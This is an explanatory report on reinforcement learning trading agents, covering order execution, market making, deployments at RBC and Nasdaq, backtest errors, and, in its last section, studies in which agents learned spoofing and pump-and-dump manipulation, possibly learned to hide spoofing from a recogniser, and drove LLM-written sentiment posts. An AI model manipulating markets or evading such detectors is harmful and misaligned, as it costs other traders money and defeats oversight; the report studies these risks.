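An agent can learn to split orders without this formula, because every oversized sale brings a lower price and so a lower reward. Macrì and Lillo trained a deep Q-network to sell 20 shares, worth $200, in ten steps. Its only inputs were the number of shares and the amount of time left. The best possible strategy was to sell the same number of shares at each step, which cost $0.2607 on average. The agent's strategy cost $0.2698, a difference of less than 0.005 per cent of the value sold.

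They then made price impact grow during the session, so that selling early cost less. The best strategy now cost $0.1449, and equal sales cost $0.2326. An agent that could also see the price achieved a little under half of the possible saving, at a cost of $0.1944. When it couldn't see the price, it did slightly worse than equal sales.

### Reacting to the order book

A fixed schedule sells the same amount whether the order book is full or nearly empty, while a learned policy can wait for new offers to arrive, or sell sooner when the price looks likely to fall. *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss model for optimal trade execution* (2014) describes an early compromise between the two. It keeps the Almgren-Chriss schedule, and the agent learns only how much of each planned sale to make, given the current spread and volume.

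More recent agents choose the whole schedule. Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, trained one in a simulator fitted to trading in France Télécom shares from 2010 to 2012. There, a purchase that empties the best price level changes the orders that follow, and the effect fades as the order book refills. Their agent outperformed the standard approaches they tested.

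Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, show more clearly what the agent gains by reacting. Their agent had 150 seconds to sell 20 or 60 lots in a simulated market where about 100 lots normally traded in that time. Every 15 seconds it could sell at once, post offers at several prices or hold back. One baseline posted the whole order at the lowest offer price, and the other posted equal slices at regular intervals. Both baselines sold any remaining lots when the time ran out. The table gives the average result for 60 lots, in ticks per lot above or below the best bid at the start.

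| Other traders in the market | Whole order posted | Equal slices | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traders | −1.09 | −1.40 | −0.72 |
| Random traders and traders who follow the imbalance | −3.36 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| Both of these and one trader with a large order | −2.51 | −1.45 | 0.23 |

In the second market, a large offer to sell tilts the order book toward selling, and the traders who follow the imbalance start selling too. The agent learned to keep much of its order out of the book at first. In the third, one trader buys or sells steadily throughout and pushes the price in one direction. The agent sold faster when this trader was selling and waited when the trader was buying.

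These averages come from 10,000 simulated sessions and include the spread and price impact but not exchange fees. The agent trained against the same kinds of simulated traders that it faced in these sessions, so its lead may be smaller against people who change their behaviour.

Duflot and Robineau (2025), in *RL-Exec*, used real order books and a fuller set of costs. Their agent learned to sell Bitcoin for dollars on data from January 2020 and was tested on February 2020. The simulation charged fees, delayed orders, filled some of them only in part and added price impact that faded over time. Under the same costs, the agent beat both selling in equal slices and a rule that sized its sales by the volume in the order book. Its advantage grew when it had longer to sell. But the test covered only one month of one asset, and the market reacted to the agent's sales only through the assumed price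 impact.

### Earning the spread

A market maker that buys much more than it sells can lose more from a fall in the price than it has earned from the spread. Market makers usually respond by lowering both quotes, so that other traders are more likely to buy from them and less likely to sell to them.

Avellaneda and Stoikov published a well-known formula for this in 2008:

centre of the quotes = mid-price − q × γ × σ² × (T − t)

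Here q is the inventory, γ is the market maker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the price per unit of time, and T − t is the time left. Suppose the mid-price is €100.00 and the market maker holds 10 lots and quotes 3 cents either side of the centre. If γ is 0.01, the variance is 4 square cents a minute and five minutes remain, the centre moves down by 10 × 0.01 × 4 × 5 = 2 cents, to €99.98. The market maker therefore bids €99.95 and offers to sell at €100.01, instead of €99.97 and €100.03. A second formula sets the width of the spread.

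An inventory penalty in the reward can lead a learning agent to similar behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent learns this behaviour less reliably. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewards based only on profit can produce ineffective and unstable agents.

The market maker that Cheridito and Weiss trained in 2026 shifts the volume of its orders between the buy and sell sides and between price levels. The version with two lots to place put most of its orders on the sell side when it held at least one lot. The version with 20 lots was less one-sided, but still favoured selling when it held ten or more. Both versions' inventories averaged close to zero over all sessions.

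For a given inventory and time, the Avellaneda-Stoikov formula shifts the market maker's quotes by the same amount whatever the order book looks like. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) notes that such models also leave out the queue of orders at each price, delays, and the tendency of volatile periods to cluster. As a result, the models can misstate a market maker's costs and profits.

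One of Cheridito and Weiss's baselines follows the same idea as the formula, though they did not test the formula itself. This rule always quotes at the best prices and posts a larger offer to sell when it owns more. Among random traders, it earned 4.26 ticks per lot with 20 lots to place, close to the learned agent's 4.66. In the hardest market, where some traders followed the order book and others followed its recent trend, it lost 1.44 ticks per lot. The best fixed rule there, which quoted one tick away from the best prices, earned 2.05, less than half the agent's 4.99.

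They think the inventory rule failed because it often rebalanced just before the price moved against it. They also measured what a trade at the best price was worth 30 seconds later. A simple market maker with 20 lots gained an average of 0.45 ticks among random traders, close to the half-tick it could expect if prices stayed still. In the hardest market it lost an average of 0.06 ticks, which is why the learned agent moved its orders away from the best prices there. As in their execution study, the results include price impact and the cost of selling any leftover inventory, but not exchange fees.

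A formula can outperform a learning agent when it describes the market well. In *Market Making with Exogenous Competition* (2024), an approximate formula scored 3.64 on average in a market with known equations, while an agent trained with PPO scored 3.14, even after 500 million rounds of training. Better tuning might have closed the gap, but it would have brought little benefit to someone who already had the formula.

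### Anticipating other traders' orders

Splitting an order lowers its cost but can make it predictable. If a fund buys the same number of shares every second, a faster trader may notice, buy ahead of the fund and sell after the fund's purchases have raised the price. Cheridito and Weiss's execution agent used a milder form of this strategy when it delayed its own sales because another trader was buying. It had to infer from recent orders and price changes whether that trader was buying or selling.

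Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, made the task easier by telling a market-making agent whether there was a large order and whether it was to buy or sell. In a real market, the agent would have to work this out from public data. A broker who passed on a client's confidential order would normally be breaking the law.

Jafree and colleagues' simulator reproduces the way real orders arrive in bursts, with each order making others more likely. The large trader bought or sold 300 shares, about 4.5 per cent of normal volume, over 300 seconds. The agent paid a fee of one basis point when it closed a position. They measured the agent's performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary.

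The agent had learned to profit from a known large buyer but not from a known large seller. Over 20 test sessions with the buyer, the agent's Sharpe ratio rose from 39.6 before the buyer arrived to 150.4 while the buyer was trading. Ratios this high are a sign that profits are easy to make in the simulator. With the seller, the ratio fell from 38.2 to −5.0.

The large buyer's cost was only 0.24 basis points when it traded alongside the agent, compared with 7.05 without the agent. If the agent had made its money by buying ahead of the large buyer, that cost should have risen. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the agent may have steadied the price or managed its inventory better, but they do not identify its strategy.

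### Do agents discover strategies?

An agent said to have "discovered" a strategy may have rediscovered a known one, combined known effects in a new way, or found something that experts cannot name. The evidence is strongest for rediscovery, because a researcher who already knows the best strategy can measure how close the agent came to it.

Macrì and Lillo's agent came very close to equal sales, but the setup made this easier. The random order sizes it tried during exploration averaged out to equal sales, and the simulated price had almost no random movement. Gufler and colleagues' agents had a harder task. In training they tried every share of wealth from 0 to 100 per cent with equal probability, yet they learned to invest more when expected returns were higher and to hold back when their own trades would move the price.

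Cheridito and Weiss's market maker is better evidence that an agent can combine known methods in a new way. Traders already knew how to control inventory and read an order book, but the agent learned how much weight to give each in different situations. In the hardest market, it made money while a rule based only on inventory lost money. However, the experiment did not compare the agent with a hand-written rule that used both inventory and the order book, so it cannot show whether an expert could have done as well.

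An agent can earn higher profits without having found a new strategy. In *DeepTraderX*, Cismaru (2024) trained a neural network to copy the prices that rule-based trading programs quoted, using about 13 million snapshots of simulated order books. The training did not reward profit, but the network matched and often beat established rule-based programs in a simulator that did not allow trades at a loss.

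The evidence that agents find strategies experts cannot name is much weaker. Jafree and colleagues' agent may have found one, because its profits rose while the large buyer's costs fell. But this may simply be because the agent tended to hold shares. During training, its median inventory was 6 when its input indicated a buyer and 4 when it indicated a seller. An agent that tends to hold shares gains when a large buyer pushes the price up and loses when a large seller pushes it down, which fits its results in both cases. Jafree and colleagues propose further work to identify the strategy, which is unexplained for now but may well be a familiar one.

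A stronger case would need an agent that kept making money on new data after researchers had accounted for the known effects, and experts who had tried and failed to explain the remaining profit. None of these experiments met that standard.

Some of a learned strategy's puzzling decisions may just be errors. Gufler and colleagues changed their agents' inputs in ways that left the expected return exactly the same, so the ideal trader would have invested the same amount each time. But the share of wealth that a single small agent invested varied with a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. An expert who looked for the reason behind one of those choices might find that there was no good one.

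## Are such agents used in real markets, and do they make money?

Trading firms use machine learning widely, but mostly to make forecasts that feed hand-written rules. Reinforcement learning is also used in live markets, for narrower tasks. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) uses it to execute clients' orders, and the Nasdaq exchange uses it to set how long certain orders must wait. There is much less public evidence of agents that choose a whole strategy, or of how much any of these systems earn.

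### What firms have told regulators

In 2022 the Dutch markets regulator, AFM, asked a sample of high-frequency trading firms about their algorithms. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* found a machine-learning component in 80 to 100 per cent of the firms' algorithms for shares and futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date). Almost all of these components forecast a price from the state of the order book. The models ranged from linear and logistic regression to neural networks and tended to have hundreds or even thousands of inputs. Many inputs were versions of the same measure, such as the order book imbalance over the last 1, 10 and 20 microseconds.

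People wrote the rules that turned these forecasts into orders. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, though most agreed that it might become promising. The figure of 80 to 100 per cent therefore refers to learned forecasts, not learned strategies. The AFM also warned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general.

The wording of a survey can change its result. AFM noticed that a firm might answer "no" when asked whether it used machine learning in trading, but "yes" when asked whether its trading algorithms used any number produced by a machine-learning model, such as a volatility estimate.

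AFM surveyed a much broader group in the first half of 2025. Its *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports the answers of 323 firms, most of them investment firms and fund managers. Only 36 were proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, and 26 of these used AI or planned to within a year. Of those 26, 65 per cent used AI to tune their trading algorithms, 62 per cent to improve trading strategies and 62 per cent to predict prices.

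Thirteen firms in the 2025 survey used reinforcement learning, or 29 per cent of those that used machine learning. The 2022 study covered a few high-frequency firms and the 2025 survey covered every type of licence, so comparing them doesn't show that use grew from nothing in three years. AFM does not say what the thirteen firms used it for. Of all the firms surveyed, 78 per cent had no plans for the next 12 months to introduce AI agents, which AFM defined as systems that can act for a user with minimal or no human intervention.

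More recent accounts also treat fully autonomous trading as a future development. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) calls for clear standards of accountability "before AI trading agents are deployed at scale". Based on discussions with its member firms, FMSB describes autonomous investment strategies as a longer-term prospect and says that direct trading applications are not currently understood to use generative AI.

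Traders take a similar view. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published on 20 November by the trade publication Risk.net. Traders have an interest in believing this. "Agentic" also often refers to systems built on language models, so their opinion is weak evidence about a reinforcement learning program that does one narrow job.

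Claims of rapid adoption also deserve some doubt. Alexander and Xiao (2026) argue in *An agentic bank?* that AI adoption has no clear definition and that firms lack a good way to measure the return on their investment.

### RBC's learned execution

RBC's investment bank launched Aiden, a platform for executing clients' share orders, in October 2020. According to the announcement in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020), Aiden is based on deep reinforcement learning. RBC calls it an industry first, though JPMorgan had introduced LOXM, a machine-learning program for executing trades, in its European share trading in 2017.

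The client decides what to buy or sell, and Aiden decides how to carry out the order within a set time. Its first algorithm tries to match or beat VWAP, the day's volume-weighted average price. A second, Aiden Arrival, followed in 2022, according to *About Aiden*, a page by RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research group. It aims for the price at the moment the order arrives. If a share costs €100.00 at that moment and the algorithm pays €100.04 on average, the 4-cent difference is called slippage. Aiden Arrival uses more than 300 inputs to reduce slippage, according to the bank's announcement in Finextra's *RBC Capital Markets unveils algo for AI-based e-trading platform*.

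RBC still presents Aiden as a current product. It has also planned to use the same technology for currencies and interest-rate products, according to the Risk.net article *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*.

RBC says that Aiden learns from experience and adjusts to the market in real time. This could mean that its weights are fixed and it responds to new conditions, for example by selling faster when buyers appear. It could also mean that Aiden changes its own weights during the day, which would make it much harder to test in advance. The bank's descriptions do not make clear which is true. RBC Borealis also gives no performance figures on its page, so readers cannot tell from it whether clients pay less than they would with an ordinary VWAP program.

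### Nasdaq's learned waiting time

Nasdaq's system is easier to examine because the exchange needed permission from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) includes Nasdaq's detailed description of the system.

The system controls the Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO), a hidden order to trade at the mid-price. An M-ELO can trade only after a short holding time, and the order on the other side must wait too. This stops a fast trader who knows that the price is about to fall from selling to a slower buyer just before it does. But a long wait can make both sides miss a good trade. Nasdaq set the holding time at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020.

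In the new version, called Dynamic M-ELO, a learned policy sets the holding time separately for each stock. Every 30 seconds it uses 142 kinds of data to decide whether to keep the holding time or to raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The policy must keep the holding time between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, but if the price becomes unusually unstable, a hand-written rule takes over and raises it to 12 milliseconds.

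Nasdaq trained the policy in a simulation based on 380 stocks in the first quarter of 2022. The training rewarded a higher fill rate (the proportion of orders that trade) and lower mark-outs (how far the price moves against a trader afterwards). Nasdaq said it would retrain the policy every week and use the new version only if it did better. Nasdaq can change the policy's weights without the SEC's approval, but needs approval to change the inputs or the permitted holding times.

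In simulation, fill rates rose by 20.3 per cent and mark-outs fell by 11.4 per cent compared with the fixed wait of 10 milliseconds. Nasdaq adds the two to get a combined improvement of 31.7 per cent, but the sum has no clear meaning because the percentages measure different things.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. In normal conditions, the learned policy never waits more than 2.5 milliseconds, so orders become ready to trade much sooner than under the old rule. Some or even most of the gain might come from the shorter wait rather than the learning. A fairer test would compare the policy with a fixed wait of, say, 1.25 milliseconds, combined with the same hand-written rule for unstable prices.

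Nasdaq finished introducing the system in the second quarter of 2024. Its chief executive, Adena Friedman, said that volumes and fill rates had each risen by 20 per cent (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*). The rise in fill rates is encouragingly close to what the simulation predicted. But the higher volume may have caused part of it, because orders find a match more easily when more people use the same order type. Friedman also said that Dynamic M-ELO is priced as a premium product, so Nasdaq can earn money from the policy without taking a position in the market.

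Aiden and Dynamic M-ELO both learn a policy, but people decide what to trade. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) describes a similar division of work at the investment manager Acadian, where AI drives trade execution and people oversee it.

### Why a good backtest can mislead

Developers usually first test a trading strategy with a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned on past data. Backtests of learning agents are especially easy to get wrong, because the agent will learn to profit from an error in the test as readily as from a real pattern in the market.

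The most common error is selection. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 strategies, none of which has any skill, and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns). With T years of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio (the typical size of its error from luck) is about:

standard error = 1 / √T

After one year it is 1. If the strategies' results are independent and follow a bell curve, the developer can expect these results from luck alone:

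| Strategies tested | Expected best one-year Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

A Sharpe ratio of 3.2 would be remarkable for a strategy chosen in advance, since a strategy without skill has less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching it. But it is the expected result for the best of 1,000 such strategies, and that strategy's expected Sharpe ratio in the following year is zero.

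A longer backtest reduces the problem but does not remove it. With ten years of data, the standard error falls to about 0.32 and the expected best result out of 1,000 falls to about 1.0, which could still attract investors.

A developer of learning agents can reach 1,000 attempts without noticing, by trying every combination of five reward formulas, five learning rates, four network sizes and ten sets of random starting weights. These agents will often trade alike, which reduces the effect. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best one-year Sharpe ratio would be about 2.3 instead of 3.2, still far above zero.

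The usual protection is to keep some data out of training and test the finished agent on it once. If the developer changes the agent after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same data, that data has helped select the agent. Readers of a published backtest can rarely tell how many times this happened.

#### Future data in the inputs

A backtest can also give an agent information that nobody had at the time. An obvious example is a program that uses the day's closing price to decide whether to buy at that morning's opening price. Rescaling the inputs can leak information in a way that is harder to spot. Developers often subtract the average from each input, since neural networks learn better from numbers of similar size. Suppose a share rose steadily from €50 to €150 over ten years, and the developer subtracts the average for the whole period, €100. The rescaled price is negative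 in the early years, before most of the rise, so the agent can learn to buy whenever it is negative. A trader in those years could not have calculated that average, because it includes later prices.

The choice of assets can also leak information about the future. A test on past prices of the companies in today's main share index leaves out most of those that shrank or went bankrupt in the meantime, which makes almost any strategy that buys shares look better.

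#### Profits that disappear at full size

Backtests that ignore price impact exaggerate how much money a correct forecast can earn. Suppose an agent correctly predicts a price rise of 6 cents, each 1,000 shares it buys at once raises the price it pays by 2 cents a share, and selling costs nothing.

A backtest that ignores price impact would show a profit of €600 on 10,000 shares. In the real market, the agent would pay 20 cents more per share and lose €1,400. It would earn the most, €45, by buying 1,500 shares at 3 cents more each. The forecast is right in every case, but the backtest shows a profit more than thirteen times the most the agent could earn, and a larger order would increase the overstatement.

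#### Markets that change

Even a careful backtest relies on past market conditions that may no longer hold. Other firms may discover the same pattern and trade on it until no profit remains, or an exchange may change its fees. Averaging results over several years can hide the decline. If a strategy earned 3 cents a share in the first year of a test and 1 cent less each year after that, its five-year average would be a profit of 1 cent a share, even though it lost 1 cent a share in the fifth year.

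Frequent retraining is the usual response. The firms in AFM's 2022 study regularly updated the weights of their forecasting models, and Nasdaq retrains because performance can decline as the data ages. But recent data is limited. The market maker in Cheridito and Weiss's *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* needed more than a million simulated sessions, far more than any real month could supply. A developer has to train on plentiful older data, scarce recent data, or a simulator that may misrepresent both the older market and the current one.

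In the 2025 survey, only 10 per cent of firms cited as a challenge model drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change. The AFM took this as a sign that most firms had not yet reached an advanced stage of AI development, not that they had solved the problem.

### What a live test would need

Live trading removes some of these errors, since an agent cannot see future prices and its orders have real price impact, but luck still affects the results. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be good, needs about four years of trading before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. The market may change in that time, and the developers will probably have retrained the agent, so the four years of results may not come from a single strategy.

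Execution is much easier to test. A broker can assign each client order at random either to the learned algorithm or to a simple one, such as a program that sells in equal slices. Suppose slippage varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 20 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), and the learned algorithm saves 1 basis point on average. With n orders in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

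standard error = 20 × √(2/n)

With 3,200 orders in each group, the standard error is 0.5 basis points, so the expected saving is two standard errors. A large broker could collect that many orders fairly quickly. It should choose the measure of success and the end date in advance so that it can't stop the test during a lucky week.

Neither RBC's descriptions of Aiden nor Nasdaq's figures after the rollout include such a comparison. Cheridito and Weiss, and separately Duflot and Robineau, compared their execution agents with simple rules, but they used simulations and recorded data. Their results make it plausible that learned execution saves money, but don't show how much it saves a real client.

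### What secrecy hides

Trading firms have little to gain from publishing their agents' inputs, rewards or results, since rivals who copied a profitable strategy would reduce its profit. The most successful agents may therefore be the least likely to appear in the public record, which could understate how profitable such agents are. Even outsiders who see a firm's total profit cannot tell how much came from a learned policy and how much from fast connections, low fees or hand-written rules.

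Brokers and fund managers that sell a product have the opposite incentive. They want clients to hear about their AI, and have little reason to announce that an expensive agent did no better than equal slices. AFM lists false or exaggerated claims about AI among the risks to investors. Researchers, too, may find a profitable backtest easier to publish than a failed one. These pressures make the systems on record look more successful than they are.

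Outsiders probably underestimate what the best private systems can do and overestimate the typical advertised one. Regulators can reduce the first problem because they can ask firms questions that competitors cannot. The Dutch regulator AFM questioned firms for its 2022 study and found no reinforcement learning in its sample. That is better evidence than a lack of press reports, but it is four years old, covers only Dutch firms and cannot rule out a secret success elsewhere.

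## Can an agent discover market manipulation that nobody asked for?

An agent can discover manipulation that nobody asked for, at least in simulated markets. Agents with no goal except profit have learned to push a price up before selling and to post orders that mislead other traders. But in some of these experiments, the researchers had built much of the manipulation into the actions they gave the agent or the formula for its reward.

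Manipulation can be profitable because traders treat orders as evidence. Market makers tend to raise their quotes after a large purchase in case the buyer is informed, but they cannot see why the buyer bought. Someone who knows nothing about the company can therefore raise the price by buying, or just by appearing to want to buy, and may then be able to sell at the higher price. An agent can learn to do this without any notion of belief or deception. If it happens to try a profitable sequence of orders during training, the profit will make it repeat the sequence.

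### A round trip that moves the price

A trader makes a round trip by buying shares and later selling all of them. Suppose a share starts at €100. Every order permanently moves the price by the square root of its size, so an order for one share moves it by €1 and an order for four shares moves it by €2. Each order trades at the average of the prices before and after it.

| Order | Price before | Price after | Price per share | Total |
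|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 | €100 | €101 | €100.50 | €100.50 paid |
| Buy 1 | €101 | €102 | €101.50 | €101.50 paid |
| Buy 1 | €102 | €103 | €102.50 | €102.50 paid |
| Buy 1 | €103 | €104 | €103.50 | €103.50 paid |
| Sell 4 | €104 | €102 | €103.00 | €412.00 received |

The four purchases cost €408 and the sale brings €412, so the trader gains €4 without knowing anything about the company. This works because four small orders move the price by €4, while one order for the same number of shares moves it by only €2. If impact were linear, at €1 a share, the sale would push the price back to €100. The trader would receive an average of €102 a share, or €408, and earn nothing.

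The same trick works in reverse. A trader who sells four borrowed shares one at a time and then buys them back in one order also gains €4.

Ordinary trading costs can remove the profit. At 50 cents for each share bought or sold, they would use up the whole €4. The profit also depends on the price change lasting. If the price returned to €100 after every order, the four purchases would cost €402 and the sale would bring in €396.

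### A deep reinforcement learning agent tries it

In a July 2026 study, Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether their DDPG agent, the actor-critic system described earlier, could learn this kind of trade without being given the market's equations. In their market, permanent impact grows with the order size raised to the power 0.1, so an order for 15 units moves the price only about 31 per cent further than an order for one. Each order also incurs a temporary cost that rises with its size, which discourages very large trades. They proved that profitable round trips exist in such a market.

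The agent trained for 500 sessions of 21 steps each. At first it switched between buying and selling, but by the end of training it bought during the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a trader who knows the correct form of the equations but must estimate their parameters from simulated orders. They also calculated a strategy for a trader who knows everything. The table gives the average profit over 1,000 new sessions, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money. Volatility is the standard deviation of the random price change at each step.

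| Strategy | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the market | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Parameters estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Parameters estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| DDPG agent, 500 training sessions | 5 | 5 | 11 |

With the same amount of data, the agent did far better than the trader who had to estimate the parameters. At medium volatility it beat the trader who had ten times as much data. But at the two lower volatilities it earned only about a fifth of what a trader with full knowledge would have earned.

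At the highest volatility, neither the agent's profit nor the profit from full knowledge was distinguishable from luck. This matters because Tsaknaki and colleagues based that level on real price data for Microsoft shares, and the other two levels are much calmer. If the agent's true average profit there were 5, as at the lower volatilities, it would take about 30,000 sessions for the measured average to be two standard errors above zero.

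No action was labelled as manipulation, but the reward and a rule about inventory largely determined that the agent would buy first and sell at the end. The reward credits every purchase with the price times the quantity, minus a cost, so buying raises the reward immediately. Tsaknaki and colleagues attribute the agent's preference for buying first to this formula. The agent sold at the end because the rule required it to finish with no inventory.

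The agent still had to learn how much to buy, and it seems to have done this well. The study's equations imply that a trader who buys equal amounts for 20 steps and sells everything in the last can expect to earn at most about 5, which is what the agent earned. Spreading the sale over the last three or four steps would roughly double that, but the agent did not find this. The study is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can tune a manipulative trade than that it can invent one.

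### Two earlier experiments

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) includes manipulation among the actions its trader can choose. The trader moves through a small grid of portfolios towards a target level of growth, and a lack of willing sellers blocks one of the squares. The trader can make honest purchases and sales or "manipulative" ones. A manipulative order that runs into the block moves the block out of the way, so the model assumes that spoofing works.

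The paper calculates the best action in each state of its model. When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most states. From one position, a spoofer could reach the target in two steps, while an honest trader needed four. Raising the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent fines, left only honest actions optimal. Making manipulation unreliable was less effective, and spoofing remained optimal in some states even when it moved the block only one time in ten. The model shows when a trader would choose a known trick, but it doesn't show whether an agent could discover one.

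Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, gave a trading program three choices at each of 800 moments: buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The program could not post and cancel orders, so spoofing was impossible. Its reward was its profit.

Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which searches by trial and error but is not reinforcement learning. The algorithm began with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions each and ran each list in a market of 900 simulated traders. It kept the 400 most profitable lists, replaced many of the others with combinations of those 400, made random changes, and repeated the process for 1,500 generations.

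In the winning list, the program bought heavily near the start, which raised the price. Simulated traders who followed the trend then bought too, and the price kept rising after the program had slowed its own purchases. The program later sold to them at the higher price. Driving up a price and then selling is known as a pump and dump, and the program found this strategy guided only by profit.

Mizuta then ran the same search on prices that the program's trades could not move. This time the program mostly bought shares that were cheap compared with their underlying value, and it did not manipulate the market. An agent trained on a replay of past prices cannot learn that provoking a reaction is profitable.

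The experiment shows that discovery is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is, because Mizuta ran the full search only once. Mizuta also tested every list against the same simulated traders with the same random numbers, so the program found 800 actions that were well timed for one particular day but could not adapt to a different one.

### Learning to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd studied a reinforcement learning agent that could post and cancel orders. The simulated market, built with ABIDES, contained 1,000 traders, each with their own estimate of the share's value, and ten fast traders who predicted price moves from order book imbalance. A spoofer could directly target only the fast traders.

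Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand to check that the market could be manipulated. The program bought shares and then posted bids slightly below the best bid. The fast traders saw the apparent demand and pushed the price up. The program kept moving its bids to stay near the best one without trading, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. It made a large profit at the fast traders' expense.

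Byrd then trained a recogniser, a neural network that scores 20 consecutive actions by one trader from 0 to 1 for how much they resemble spoofing. The training and test data contained about 2.6 million such sequences, of which 3.2 per cent came from the hand-written spoofer. For each action, the network used only whether the trader placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. The sequence matters because buying, posting bids, selling and then cancelling the bids looks like spoofing, but the same actions in a different sequence may be innocent.

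The recogniser made only 37 errors on roughly half a million sequences outside its training data. However, all of its spoofing examples came from variants of one program. It had learned to recognise that program's behaviour, which is easier than recognising every way to mislead a market.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with Q-learning agents. A restricted agent could only buy at the available price, sell, or wait. An unrestricted agent could also post a bid below the current price, cancel its orders, or cancel a bid and post a new one. Both had the reward described earlier, based only on trading profit and a small fee for each request. They trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd measured their results over the next ten.

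The table shows average results per day. The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, whose results Byrd reports separately. The unrestricted agent's profit is for bids of 2,500 shares, but its recogniser score is an average over all the bid sizes tested.

| Trader | Profit | Recogniser score | Average loss of a fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
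| Restricted agent | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Unrestricted agent | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Agent with shaped reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Agent with reranked actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

The unrestricted agent had learned to spoof. With other bid sizes it earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day. Its reward did not refer to spoofing, and no single action was spoofing on its own. But the actions were well suited to spoofing, since one cancelled a bid and reposted it near the current price, as the hand-written spoofer did. Byrd had also confirmed in advance that a fixed policy could spoof with these actions. The agent still had to find the profitable sequence itself, which makes this stronger evidence of discovery than the DDPG study.

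The harm was much larger than the agent's profit. Multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders of each kind gives a combined loss of about $7 million a day for the ten fast traders. The agent collected less than 1 per cent of that. Almost all the rest went to the 1,000 other traders, who happened to benefit from trading at distorted prices.

### Teaching the agent to stop

Byrd's first remedy, reward shaping, reduces the reward for a profitable trade when the agent's recent actions resemble spoofing:

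new reward = reward × (1 − recogniser score)

In training, a $1,000 profit counts as $1,000 if the score is 0 but only $100 if the score is 0.9. The agent still keeps the full $1,000 in its account but has much less incentive to repeat what it did.

The average score fell from 0.755 to 0.072, and the agent's profit fell by about two-thirds, from $61,764 to $19,987. The agent also avoided the unrestricted agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders accepted that agent's misleading bids.

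The second remedy, action reranking, intervenes before the agent acts. The program adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, scores the result, and multiplies the action's estimated value by 1 minus the score. In the earlier example of Boltzmann exploration, the agent bought 48 per cent of the time. If buying would complete a sequence with a score of 0.9 and the other actions scored 0, the value of buying would fall from 2.235 to about 0.22 and the agent would buy 11 per cent of the time. This remedy reduced profit slightly less than reward shaping did. Its flaw is that a high score moves a negative estimated value closer to zero, which makes the action more likely.

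Byrd concludes that both agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the fast traders' losses leave some doubt. A typical fast trader lost about $86,000 a day to the agent with the shaped reward, nearly 50 times as much as to the restricted agent. Some of this difference may come from legitimate use of the extra actions, but the agent may also have found a way to mislead the fast traders that was absent from the recogniser's training data. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the recogniser can detect.

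A remedy of this kind could teach an agent to hide its spoofing. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, describes an experiment in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as ordinary market making. Byrd's agents had a similar incentive, because they could lower their spoofing scores either by spoofing less or by spoofing in ways the recogniser would miss. A fairer test would check the trained agent with a second recogniser that was not used in training, and would also measure the harm to other traders.

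Restricting the agent's actions is the more reliable remedy. The restricted agent's score was practically zero because it could not post a misleading bid. But that restriction would rule out market making, which depends on posting and cancelling orders.

### Influencing what other traders read

An agent can also try to change beliefs through words. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected a deep reinforcement learning agent to Meta's language model Llama 3.2. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to trade and picked a number between −1 and 1. The program turned this number into an instruction such as "extremely negative", and the language model wrote a social media post about the share in that tone.

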